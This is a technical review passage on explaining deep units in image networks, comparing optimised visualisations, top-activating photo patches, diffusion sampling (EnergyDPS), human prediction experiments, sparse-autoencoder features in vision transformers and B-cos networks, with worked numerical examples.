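Zhu and Cangelosi optimised images in Fourier coordinates for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four produced red and black spots for the ladybird class, but the transformer's images were more diffuse. They credit the Fourier coordinates with suppressing fine noise, but the update they give doesn't scale the waves. Without scaling, plain gradient ascent takes the same steps as it would on pixels, apart from an overall step size, so more of the suppression may come from the random transformations they also use.

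### Borrowing structure from photographs

Stronger methods learn from real photographs what an image should look like. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues used a generator, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers *z* into a realistic image G(z). The search adjusts *z* to maximise the unit's activation, a(G(z)), so it can only return images that the generator can produce.

*Feature Visualization* ranks this kind of method as the most photorealistic, but warns that it may be unclear what came from the unit and what from the generator. If a unit responds to fur and the generator has learned that fur belongs to animals, the picture may show a whole dog, even though the unit might be just as active without the eyes and legs.

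Fel and colleagues' MACO (2023) takes much less from photographs. It fixes the strength of every wave at its typical value in natural images and optimises only the phases. Phases alone can preserve a photograph's edges, so optimising them can still produce many different shapes. The fixed strengths stop fine noise from dominating the image, but they also give every image a typical mix of coarse and fine detail. For a unit that detects a single pattern of stripes, the image would contain those stripes at their typical strength, along with many other waves that the unit ignores.

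VITAL, which Gorgun and colleagues introduced in 2025, optimises an image so that the statistics of its features in the network match those of real photographs. This constrains the middle layers as well as the pixels, but the resulting image depends on the choice of photographs.

### Sampling instead of maximising

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that maximising is the wrong goal even with a good constraint, because the single best image can be very unlike typical ones. For example, if an image's 150,528 pixel values vary independently, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable image is blank and has a length of 0, but almost every image drawn at random has a length close to 388.

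They look instead for a distribution of images that has a given average activation and otherwise stays as close as possible to natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image and a(x) its activation, the solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x)),

where β sets how strongly the activation matters.

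Suppose 90% of photographs give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. With exp(β) = 10, the three groups have weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 1, so they make up about 32%, 32% and 36% of the samples. Maximising the activation would show only the last group.

The EnergyDPS method samples images with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation for that estimate, and moves the noisy image slightly in the direction that increases the activation.

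Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a convolutional version of DINOv3, an image encoder. They studied features rather than single units because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A feature here is a pattern of activity that a second network learns to pick out. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that excite the feature.

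| 100 random features | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic scores of image quality, and higher is better. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made the images. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, also gave EnergyDPS the highest ratings, 2.90 and 3.09.

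The quality scores are weak evidence that the pictures explain the features, because a generator trained on photographs should produce natural-looking images for any feature. The ratings are better evidence, and the similar activations make the comparison fairer. But a clear picture can still misrepresent the feature. A stricter test would measure how well a rater's description predicts which new photographs activate the feature.

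Zhou and colleagues also asked raters to describe the shared concept in words. The descriptions varied only slightly less for EnergyDPS (0.251) than for DiffExplainer (0.264), so raters gave EnergyDPS higher ratings but agreed little more about what its pictures showed. The researchers acknowledge that a model of natural images may miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to. Their method is also slower and uses more memory than ordinary optimisation.

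### Several images for one unit

Showing several images per unit answers the objection about invariance more directly. *Feature Visualization* optimises a set of images together, with an extra term that encourages variety by penalising images with similar Gram matrices. An image's Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of feature maps responds together, summed over all positions.

For one feature map in InceptionV1, ordinary optimisation produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the map detects the tops of dogs' heads. Optimising for a diverse set of images produced some without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur seemed a better description. Photographs that strongly activated the map supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. Another map responded to several kinds of ball, and a third to cats, foxes and cars.

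The extra term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, just to make the images differ, and it may mix types that a person would separate, such as footballs and golf balls. Gram matrices also ignore position, so the term treats an image and a shifted copy of it as the same. The resulting images therefore won't show that a unit tolerates shifts, which is one of the main invariances that pooling provides.

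Nguyen and colleagues' multifaceted visualisation, also from 2016, starts the search from different kinds of photographs that excite the unit. In the five-pixel example, starting from image A, (0, 3, 0, 2, 0), produces the first final image in the table, and starting from image B, (3, 0, 2, 0, 0), produces the second. This reveals the shift, but the method needs photographs, which optimisation otherwise does not, and it can find only the variants that those photographs lead to. *Feature Visualization* describes the method's success as limited.

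### Do the images reflect how a network handles photographs?

An optimised image can excite a unit strongly without showing how the unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks in which a unit's optimised image is unrelated to its responses to photographs.

One of their networks contains a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimised image shows a doughnut. They took a feather unit *F* and a doughnut unit *D* from InceptionV1 and trained a detector *E* that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image. With a large constant *k*, the new unit computes

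A = max(D − kE, 0) + max(F − k(1 − E), 0).

If k = 100 and a photograph gives F = 8 and D = 2, the first term is zero and A = 8. During optimisation E is 0, so the second term is zero and the search maximises D. The detector can easily distinguish optimised images from photographs because optimised images start as noise and never look like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues replaced every class unit in this way, and top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

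They also manipulated ResNet-50 without a detector. They added units that stay at zero for photographs but respond to the much larger activations that optimised images produce. All 512 feature maps in one layer then had nearly the same optimised image, and accuracy didn't change. Someone inspecting a network built by another party therefore can't rely on these images alone.

Few networks contain such traps, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They optimised images for a class and compared their activations in each layer with those of photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimised images' scores stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

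They conclude that optimised images don't explain how a network processes photographs. The result shows that an optimised image is a poor substitute for a photograph in the middle layers, but it doesn't establish the broader conclusion. The test compares all the activations in a layer, while a class unit may depend heavily on only a few of them, and those few could be similar for both images even if the rest differ. The test also covers only one network and the techniques of *Feature Visualization*, so newer methods might do better.

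Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what we can infer from the images that give a unit's highest and lowest activations. Without looking at those images, we can guess that any new image gives an activation halfway between the two extremes, and our error will be at most half the range. They show that no method of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error, even if we know that the unit belongs to a neural network or that it is linear within regions.

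Geirhos and colleagues' negative result holds even for weighted sums of more than one pixel, as in the simple first-layer case, because they let each pixel range from 0 to 1. Under that limit, the units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ have the same strongest image, (1, 1), and the same weakest, (0, 0), but for (1, 0) they give 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. If we fix the image's length instead, we can recover the weighted sum completely, since the strongest image gives the direction of the weights and the two extreme activations give their size and the bias.

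Fixing the image's length doesn't solve the problem for deep units, because an image that activates the unit most strongly reveals the effective weights only in its own region of input space. The theorem shows that any way of interpreting these images fails for some function, but not that it usually fails for trained units. It also assumes that we see only the extremes, so it doesn't cover EnergyDPS, whose samples needn't be extreme.

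Geirhos and colleagues still consider optimised images useful for exploring a network, but recommend against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They advise combining these images with other evidence, including real images that excite the unit.

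## Do real image patches explain a deep unit better than generated pictures?

The real images that Geirhos and colleagues recommend are easy to find. A program runs a large collection of photographs through the network, records the unit's activation for each one, and displays those with the highest values, often cropped to the unit's receptive field. The method needs no gradient, penalty or generator, so every detail shown comes from a real photograph.

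### Searching for the strongest patches

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, applied this method to a version of AlexNet they had trained to find objects. They picked a unit in the last pooling layer and treated it as an object detector. They ran about 10 million image regions through the network and sorted them by the unit's activation. After dropping regions that overlapped too much with a higher-ranked one, they displayed the top 16, with the unit's receptive field outlined in white.

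One unit responded to red blobs, another to text, and a third to both dog faces and arrays of dots. Girshick and colleagues did not average the regions because they wanted to keep this variety visible. Showing patches separately can also reveal an invariance that a single picture would not show. For the five-pixel unit, images A and B would both appear near the top because both give an activation of 5, and a viewer could see that a one-pixel shift does not change the activation.

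Zeiler and Fergus credit earlier patch displays to *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013). However, the visualisation section of *DeCAF* plots each photograph as a point, close to others that produce similar activations across a whole layer. Such a plot doesn't show what a single unit responds to.

### How much of the receptive field matters

A unit in AlexNet's last pooling layer has a receptive field 195 pixels across, in an image 227 pixels across, so cropping the image to that field removes little. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) measured how much of that area actually affects the unit. It used two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained to classify objects from ImageNet and the other to classify scenes from Places, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene.

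They searched about 200,000 photographs for those that activated a unit most. They covered a small square of each selected photograph, 11 pixels wide, with a random pattern and recorded how much the activation changed. Moving the square three pixels at a time produced about 5,000 covered copies of each photograph and a map of the regions that affected the activation. They then centered the maps on the unit's position and averaged them.

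| Width in pixels | Theoretical | Measured, Places | Measured, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, after pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Layer 2, after pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Layer 3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Layer 4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Layer 5, after pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the last row, the measured field covers about 14% of the theoretical area, so a patch cropped to the theoretical field would consist mostly of pixels that hardly affect the unit.

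Zhou and colleagues report this gap without explaining it. A likely cause is that far fewer paths lead to a unit from the edge of its receptive field than from the middle. Take five layers of filters, each three pixels wide with a stride of 1, which give a receptive field of 11 pixels. The numbers of paths from these pixels to the unit are

1, 5, 15, 30, 45, 51, 45, 30, 15, 5, 1.

The middle five pixels have 201 of the 243 paths, or 83%, while each outermost pixel has only one. Learned weights could make up for this only if the filters' largest weights were consistently at their outer edges.

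Max pooling narrows the receptive field further on any one image. A unit in AlexNet's last pooling layer copies a single value from the layer below, and that value depends on a region 163 pixels across. Small changes to pixels outside that region don't affect the unit unless they change which value is largest.

The measurement may also miss regions that matter only in combination. If a unit responds to grass, covering one small square leaves plenty of grass visible, so the activation may barely change, even though removing all the grass would stop the unit from responding.

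Zhou and colleagues used the measured fields to cut out the relevant part of each photograph, then showed crowd workers the 60 strongest examples for each unit. The workers named a common theme and marked the examples that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of the examples. Themes were more often colours and simple elements in the early layers and objects in the later ones. The strongest examples therefore usually share something that people can name, but the unit may respond to something else that they also share.

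### What the strongest examples can hide

A viewer can't tell from a patch alone which parts of it affect the unit's activation. Suppose a dataset contains only image A, (0, 3, 0, 2, 0), and copies of it at other contrasts. A unit that adds both pooled values and a unit that uses only the first would rank these images in the same order, so their displays would be identical. If the second edge is removed, leaving (0, 3, 0, 0, 0), the first unit's activation falls from 5 to 3, while the other's stays at 3.

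Objects in photographs also tend to appear in the same surroundings. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well those surroundings can substitute for the object itself. They trained simple classifiers to recognise 148 concepts, such as a dog or a building, from the activations of a layer in ResNet-50. These classifiers were right 81% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. For each concept, they then trained a second classifier on images that the first had mistaken for the concept, with no examples of the concept itself. The second classifiers were still right 74% of the time.

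A detector for whatever usually surrounds a horse could therefore have many horses among its strongest examples. The classifiers combine many units, but a viewer could misread a single unit in the same way. Deconvolutional networks were meant to address this problem, as in Zeiler and Fergus's example of a feature map that responded to background grass.

A unit's strongest examples may also differ from the images that activate it moderately. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examines 15 units in one layer of InceptionV1 that earlier researchers had identified as bus detectors. For 12 of them, the four published example pictures included a bus. But each of the 15 was active on more than 70% of the images outside the bus class.

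A unit counts as active at any value above zero, even if its response is weak, and the average activation was two to six times as high for the class as for other images. The preference for buses is real, but "bus detector" describes only the strongest activations. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite Fong and Vedaldi's recommendation to show images from several levels of activation.

### Choosing between two photographs

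*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people learn more from real images or optimised ones. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs and had to choose the one that strongly activated a feature map in InceptionV1. The other photograph was among those that activated it least.

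Participants saw the two photographs beside nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. The references were either photographs or images optimised with the techniques of *Feature Visualization*. As a control, they also did some trials without references.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 92% of trials with real references and 82% with optimised ones. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with real references than with optimised ones.

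In a second experiment, 23 people scored 91% with real references and 72% with optimised ones, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, the scores were 73% and 64%. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, and choosing feature maps with especially clear optimised images made little difference.

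The task may favour real references because participants can match photographs by overall resemblance. If all nine references show dogs, the photograph of a dog is probably the right answer, whether the feature map responds to fur, eyes or the lawn. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations should mainly account for a network's responses to natural images. This justifies the task as a test of prediction, but a participant can predict well without knowing which feature matters.

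### Covering part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) removed this shortcut in a follow-up experiment. Both choices were copies of the same photograph, each with a different 90-pixel-wide square covered. One square lowered the feature map's activation as much as possible, and the other left it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

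Optimised images should do well here if, as their supporters claim, they isolate the features that cause a unit to respond. The experiment involved 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each of five conditions after quality checks on their answers. Each participant saw only one kind of reference:

- nine optimised images
- nine photographs
- a mixture of five photographs and four optimised images
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important square
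- no references

Participants were right 67% of the time with optimised images, between 66% and 67% with the other three kinds of reference, and 60% with none. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

Simple rules that ignored the references did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy with the more visible main object was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. Participants may therefore have reached most of their correct answers by knowing that networks tend to respond to objects.

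This result suggests that much of the advantage of real references in the earlier task came from resemblance between whole photographs. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of image are equally informative, because a hard task can hide differences between them. A large square may cover both a dog's eye and most of its face, so the test can't show whether a participant knows which of them matters. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape of the squares limit the test's precision.

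### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

All these results came from InceptionV1, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original two-photograph task with nine networks. The largest had 89 million weights, compared to InceptionV1's 6.8 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 crowd workers took part, and the experiment covered 767 units. It left out the very first convolutional layers because people can interpret those more directly by looking at the filters.

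With real references, participants scored around 80% for every network. They scored lower with optimised images. Researchers had expected a network trained to resist adversarial examples to give clearer optimised images, and participants did score significantly higher with its optimised images than with those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but real references still helped far more. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

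For two of the networks, both versions of ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues also made the choice harder by keeping the same extreme references but replacing the two photographs with less extreme ones. At the easiest of these harder levels, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so about one photograph in a hundred would activate the unit more. Accuracy fell sharply with real references and almost to chance with optimised ones.

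The unit could respond to something different at the 99th percentile than at the very top, which would make the references irrelevant. The measured distributions of activations make this less likely, because they have a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme images. They don't rule it out, because dog faces and arrays of dots could produce overlapping ranges of activation. Either way, the nine strongest photographs seem to be a poor guide to a unit's response to most other photographs.

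### What the experiments measure

*Feature Visualization* and similar work rely on a person judging whether a picture makes sense. These experiments are stricter because there is a right answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines an explanation's utility as how much more accurate people are with it than without it. By this measure, real references added about 40 percentage points in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, and optimised images added about 30. In the covering task, both added about 7 points.

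But a participant only has to say which of two photographs activates the unit more, not how high the activation is or what the unit contributes to the network's answer. The tasks also don't measure whether people can use a picture to find and correct a fault, which the same review treats as a separate kind of utility. Zeiler and Fergus used their projections to find such a fault when they traced the aliasing in AlexNet to its stride.

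Testing every unit with people is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that covering the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures, but two simple candidates did not predict how well people understood a unit: how concentrated its activation was within the feature map and how rarely it was active.

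Improved optimisation methods might still produce pictures that explain a deep unit better than real photographs do. Zimmermann and colleagues' comparisons used the techniques of *Feature Visualization*, and people rate the pictures from EnergyDPS as clearer than those from some older methods. But people rated only generated images, so the ratings don't show whether EnergyDPS would explain a unit better than real patches.

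None of the three prediction experiments included pictures from a deconvolutional network or guided backpropagation, so they did not test the claim that back-projections explain a unit better than plain patches. The closest condition used blurred photographs, which direct the viewer to the part that matters, as a back-projection does, but these helped no more than unblurred ones. A back-projection might still do better because it can pick out structure within that part, such as the eyes in a dog's face.

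## Does the limit disappear in networks without pooling?

Many later image networks have no max pooling, so they are a test of how much pooling contributes to the lack of a fixed picture. ReLUs still make a unit's pixel weights depend on the image in Springenberg and colleagues' all-convolutional network and in the invertible i-RevNet. Vision transformers are a broader test because they also replace most of the convolutions.

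### The first layer of a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. This step is a convolution whose stride equals the width of its filters (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*). In ViT-B/16, a common version, the filters are 16 pixels wide and move 16 pixels at a time, so a 224 × 224 pixel image becomes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens.

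Each number in a token is a weighted sum of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values, with the same weights for every image. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned list of numbers that marks where the patch lies. The embedding acts like a bias that differs from patch to patch, so it doesn't change the weights. Each set of weights can therefore be displayed as a colour picture 16 pixels across, like a first-layer filter in a convolutional network. Some vision transformers start with several convolutional layers instead, and only the first of these has filters that act directly on pixels.

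### Attention, normalisation and GELU

After the first layer, a series of blocks without max pooling updates the tokens. Each block has an attention step, which combines information from different patches, and a small network that processes each token separately.

In attention, each token's new value is a weighted average of values computed from all the tokens. To find the weights, the program computes a score for each pair of tokens. A softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides the results by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. If *X* holds the tokens, the output is

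A(X)VX,

where *V* is a learned matrix that produces the values and A(X) holds the attention weights. *V* is the same for every image, but A(X) is not.

Suppose an image has two patches of one pixel each, and a pixel's value serves as both its score and its value.

| Image | Attention weights | Output of attention | Output of max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.88 | 1.76 | 2 |
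| 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

Attention acts here like a softer version of max pooling. The first two images give the same output through opposite weights, and their average gives a lower output.

Attention also makes the gradient differ from the weights that reproduce the output. In a network of ReLUs and max pooling, the two are equal. In the attention example, the weights for the image (2, 0) are (0.88, 0.12), but the gradient is (1.09, −0.09), because changing a pixel also changes the attention weights. Raising the second pixel from 0 to 0.1 lowers the output from 1.762 to 1.753, even though that pixel's weight is positive.

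Normalisation and GELU would also make the pixel weights depend on the image, even without attention. Normalisation subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. It turns both (−1, 1) and (−2, 2) into (−1, 1), so the numbers in the second list get half as much weight. GELU, which the small networks use, is a smooth version of the ReLU that multiplies a number *z* by Φ(z). Satkiewicz and colleagues used this kind of factor only in the backward pass. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) treat Φ(z) as a weight that depends on the input.

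### Sparse autoencoder features

Units in vision transformers respond to several unrelated things even more often than units in convolutional networks, according to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). Researchers therefore often display features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The version in this paper computes

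z = TopK(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂z + b,

where *x* holds the layer's activations, *z* the features and x̂ the reconstruction. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to *x* as possible.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). For the activations (3, 3), the features get values of about 3, 3 and 4.2. If TopK keeps only the largest value, the third feature alone reconstructs (3, 3), so one feature represents the joint activity of both units.

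A feature doesn't have fixed pixel weights either. The activations it is computed from already depend on the image in the ways described above, and which features TopK keeps also varies with the image.

The researchers trained autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers: DINOv2, CLIP (which matches images with text), and one trained on labelled images. They labelled 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all. In the early layers, showing the whole images that most activated a feature was uninformative, because many features were active in only a few patches, sometimes just one. Showing the most active patches made these features much easier to interpret.

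One early feature detected L-shaped corners that were well aligned with the patch grid, but it did not respond when the grid split a corner between patches. A small shift of the image can therefore stop it from responding. Max pooling reduces this kind of sensitivity.

In later layers, more features represented objects and their parts, such as the foreheads of various animals. A single patch explains these features less completely, because attention may have brought in information from anywhere in the image.

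Some features responded to a fixed position whatever the image showed. No pattern of pixels can represent such a feature, so the researchers plotted its average activation at each position instead.

They also rated 640 displays per layer without knowing whether each showed a feature or a single unit. Sixteen non-experts did the same task. Both groups found features easier to interpret than units in every layer, although scores were lower in the middle layers. These ratings are weaker evidence than the two-photograph experiments with convolutional networks, because a rater can see a pattern in a display without being able to predict which new images activate the feature.

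The same paper describes optimised images as less effective than real ones and less interpretable in vision transformers. But the studies it cites for this (Borowski et al. and Geirhos et al.) tested convolutional networks.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) uses optimised images alongside top-activating images and heat maps of the regions that activate a feature. Its autoencoders read the final representation of ResNet-18 or ViT-B/16, just before classification. For one ResNet-18 feature, optimisation from noise produced objects with a golf-ball texture. The top images for another feature showed churches and tower-shaped petrol pumps. When Flovik changed the classifier's weights to suppress this "tower" feature, accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches.

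This edit is good evidence that the network relies on the feature to recognise some petrol pumps. It is weaker evidence on whether optimised images can explain the middle layers, because the strongest features in Flovik's ResNet-18 each belonged mainly to one class. Their optimised images are therefore close to the class images that researchers could already make.

### Explaining features through earlier features

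Another way to explain a deep feature is to trace it to features in earlier layers rather than to pixels. The residual replacement model does this by estimating how strongly each feature affects those in the next layer. For example, a feature that detected upward-bulging curves depended on simpler curve and line detectors, which depended on contrasts between colours.

The estimates use gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers, so the researchers removed or rescaled some of the backward paths, including those through attention and normalisation. They scored how well the selected features alone reproduce the network's answer. In the transformer trained on labelled images, the change raised this score from 74.2% to 94.1%.

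The method can also expose a network's reliance on misleading features. For example, the class "freight car" depended partly on a graffiti feature, because many freight cars in the training photographs had graffiti on them. The researchers removed a misleading feature of this kind from each of seven classes. The score for distinguishing real class members from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

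### Making the projection exact

In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) changed the network to make its pixel weights easier to read. The effective weights of an ordinary ReLU network already give an exact projection for each image if the network has no biases. But most networks have biases, which leave part of the activation unassigned to any pixel, and the weights usually look like noise.

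The B-cos transform replaces each weighted sum with

B-cos(x; w) = (w · x) × |cos θ|^(B−1),

where *w* has a length of 1, θ is the angle between *w* and the input *x*, and *B* is a number chosen before training. With B = 1 this is a plain weighted sum. A larger *B* reduces the output when the input and the weights point in different directions. The table uses w = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2, and all three inputs have a length of 5.

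| Input | cos θ | Plain weighted sum | B-cos output | Weights applied to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| 4, 3 | 0.96 | 4.8 | 4.61 | 0.58, 0.77 |
| 5, 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.36, 0.48 |

The last column is *w* multiplied by |cos θ|. Each layer therefore multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input, and a network of *L* layers reduces to

y = W_L … W₂W₁x = W(x)x.

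These layers have no biases, so the pixel contributions to any unit add up exactly to its activation. Böhle and colleagues also removed the ReLUs, max pooling and batch normalisation. In their ImageNet networks, each unit outputs the larger of two B-cos transforms, and which one is larger also depends on the image.

The pixel contributions add up exactly to the output, but W(x) is not the gradient. For the input (5, 0), raising the second pixel to 0.1 raises the output from 1.8 to 1.897. The second pixel's weight of 0.48 accounts for only 0.048 of that increase, about half. The rest comes from the input moving closer to the direction of *w*.

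### Why training aligns the weights with the image

A B-cos unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only if the input points in the same direction as the weights. The whole network reaches its upper limit only if the units in every layer do. The training loss rewards a high score for the correct class, so training aligns the weights with patterns typical of that class. Raising *B* strengthens this effect. At a cosine of 0.6, a unit gives 60% of its maximum output with B = 1 but only 36% with B = 2.

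B-cos networks also address the difference between a filter and the pattern it detects. In Haufe and colleagues' two-pixel example, the filter (1, −1) recovers the signal from the pixels (6, 5) by cancelling the distractor. Scaled to a length of 1, this filter gives a plain weighted sum of 0.71. A B-cos network multiplies that sum by the cosine between the filter and the input, which is only 0.09, so the output is 0.06. A filter that works mainly by cancelling is therefore of little use in a B-cos network.

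But if training makes W(x) resemble the image, a clear picture might simply redraw the photograph, as guided backpropagation can.

### Localisation and accuracy

The grid pointing game checks whether a network's pictures change with the class. It joins photographs of different classes into a grid, usually 3 by 3. For each class, it measures the share of the positive contribution that falls on that class's photograph. A map spread evenly over nine photographs would score 11%.

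Arya and colleagues applied this test to B-cos networks trained from scratch and to ordinary networks that they converted. To convert a trained network, they set *B* to 2, removed the biases and trained it further.

| ResNet-18 | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| B-cos, trained from scratch | 68.5% | 87.4% |
| Converted, biases kept | 71.2% | 47.2% |
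| Converted, biases removed | 71.5% | 87.6% |

Removing the biases nearly doubled the localisation score without reducing accuracy. The high scores are good evidence that the pictures depend on the class. But a picture that reproduced the whole of the correct photograph would also get a perfect score, so the test doesn't show whether the pictures mark the right details within an object.

In the original 2022 experiments, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points in three of four networks and rose by 0.6 in the fourth, VGG-11. Training and running the networks took up to 60% longer. Arya and colleagues found that these effects vary a great deal across a wider range of networks.

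| Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Ordinary | B-cos, from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-Ti, a small vision transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

Converted networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones in five of the twelve cases tested, but the comparison favours them because they had up to 90 more passes through the training images. The most accurate ordinary network in the table also lost the most accuracy when converted, 3.6 points.

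### An exact picture for each image

W(x) still changes with the image, because the cosines do. Böhle and colleagues visualised units from a deep layer of a B-cos DenseNet-121, including one for wheels and one for faces. The units tolerated changes in colour, size and pose, and each had a separate picture for every photograph shown. Each of the wheel unit's pictures gives the exact weights, but only for its own photograph, whereas a first-layer filter has the same weights for every photograph.

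In vision transformers, even the summed contributions of all pixels don't account for the whole activation. Böhle, Singh and colleagues kept the position embeddings in their B-cos versions, so part of each activation can come from a patch's position rather than from its pixels.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) places sparse autoencoders without biases inside B-cos networks. Pixel contributions then add up to a feature's activation, and feature contributions add up to the class score. For one photograph of a school bus, a feature for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score. The network computes its answer from the autoencoder's reconstruction, so no part of the score bypasses the features. The residual replacement model instead has an error term for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In *FaCT*, the yellow feature's pixel weights still apply only to that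 photograph.
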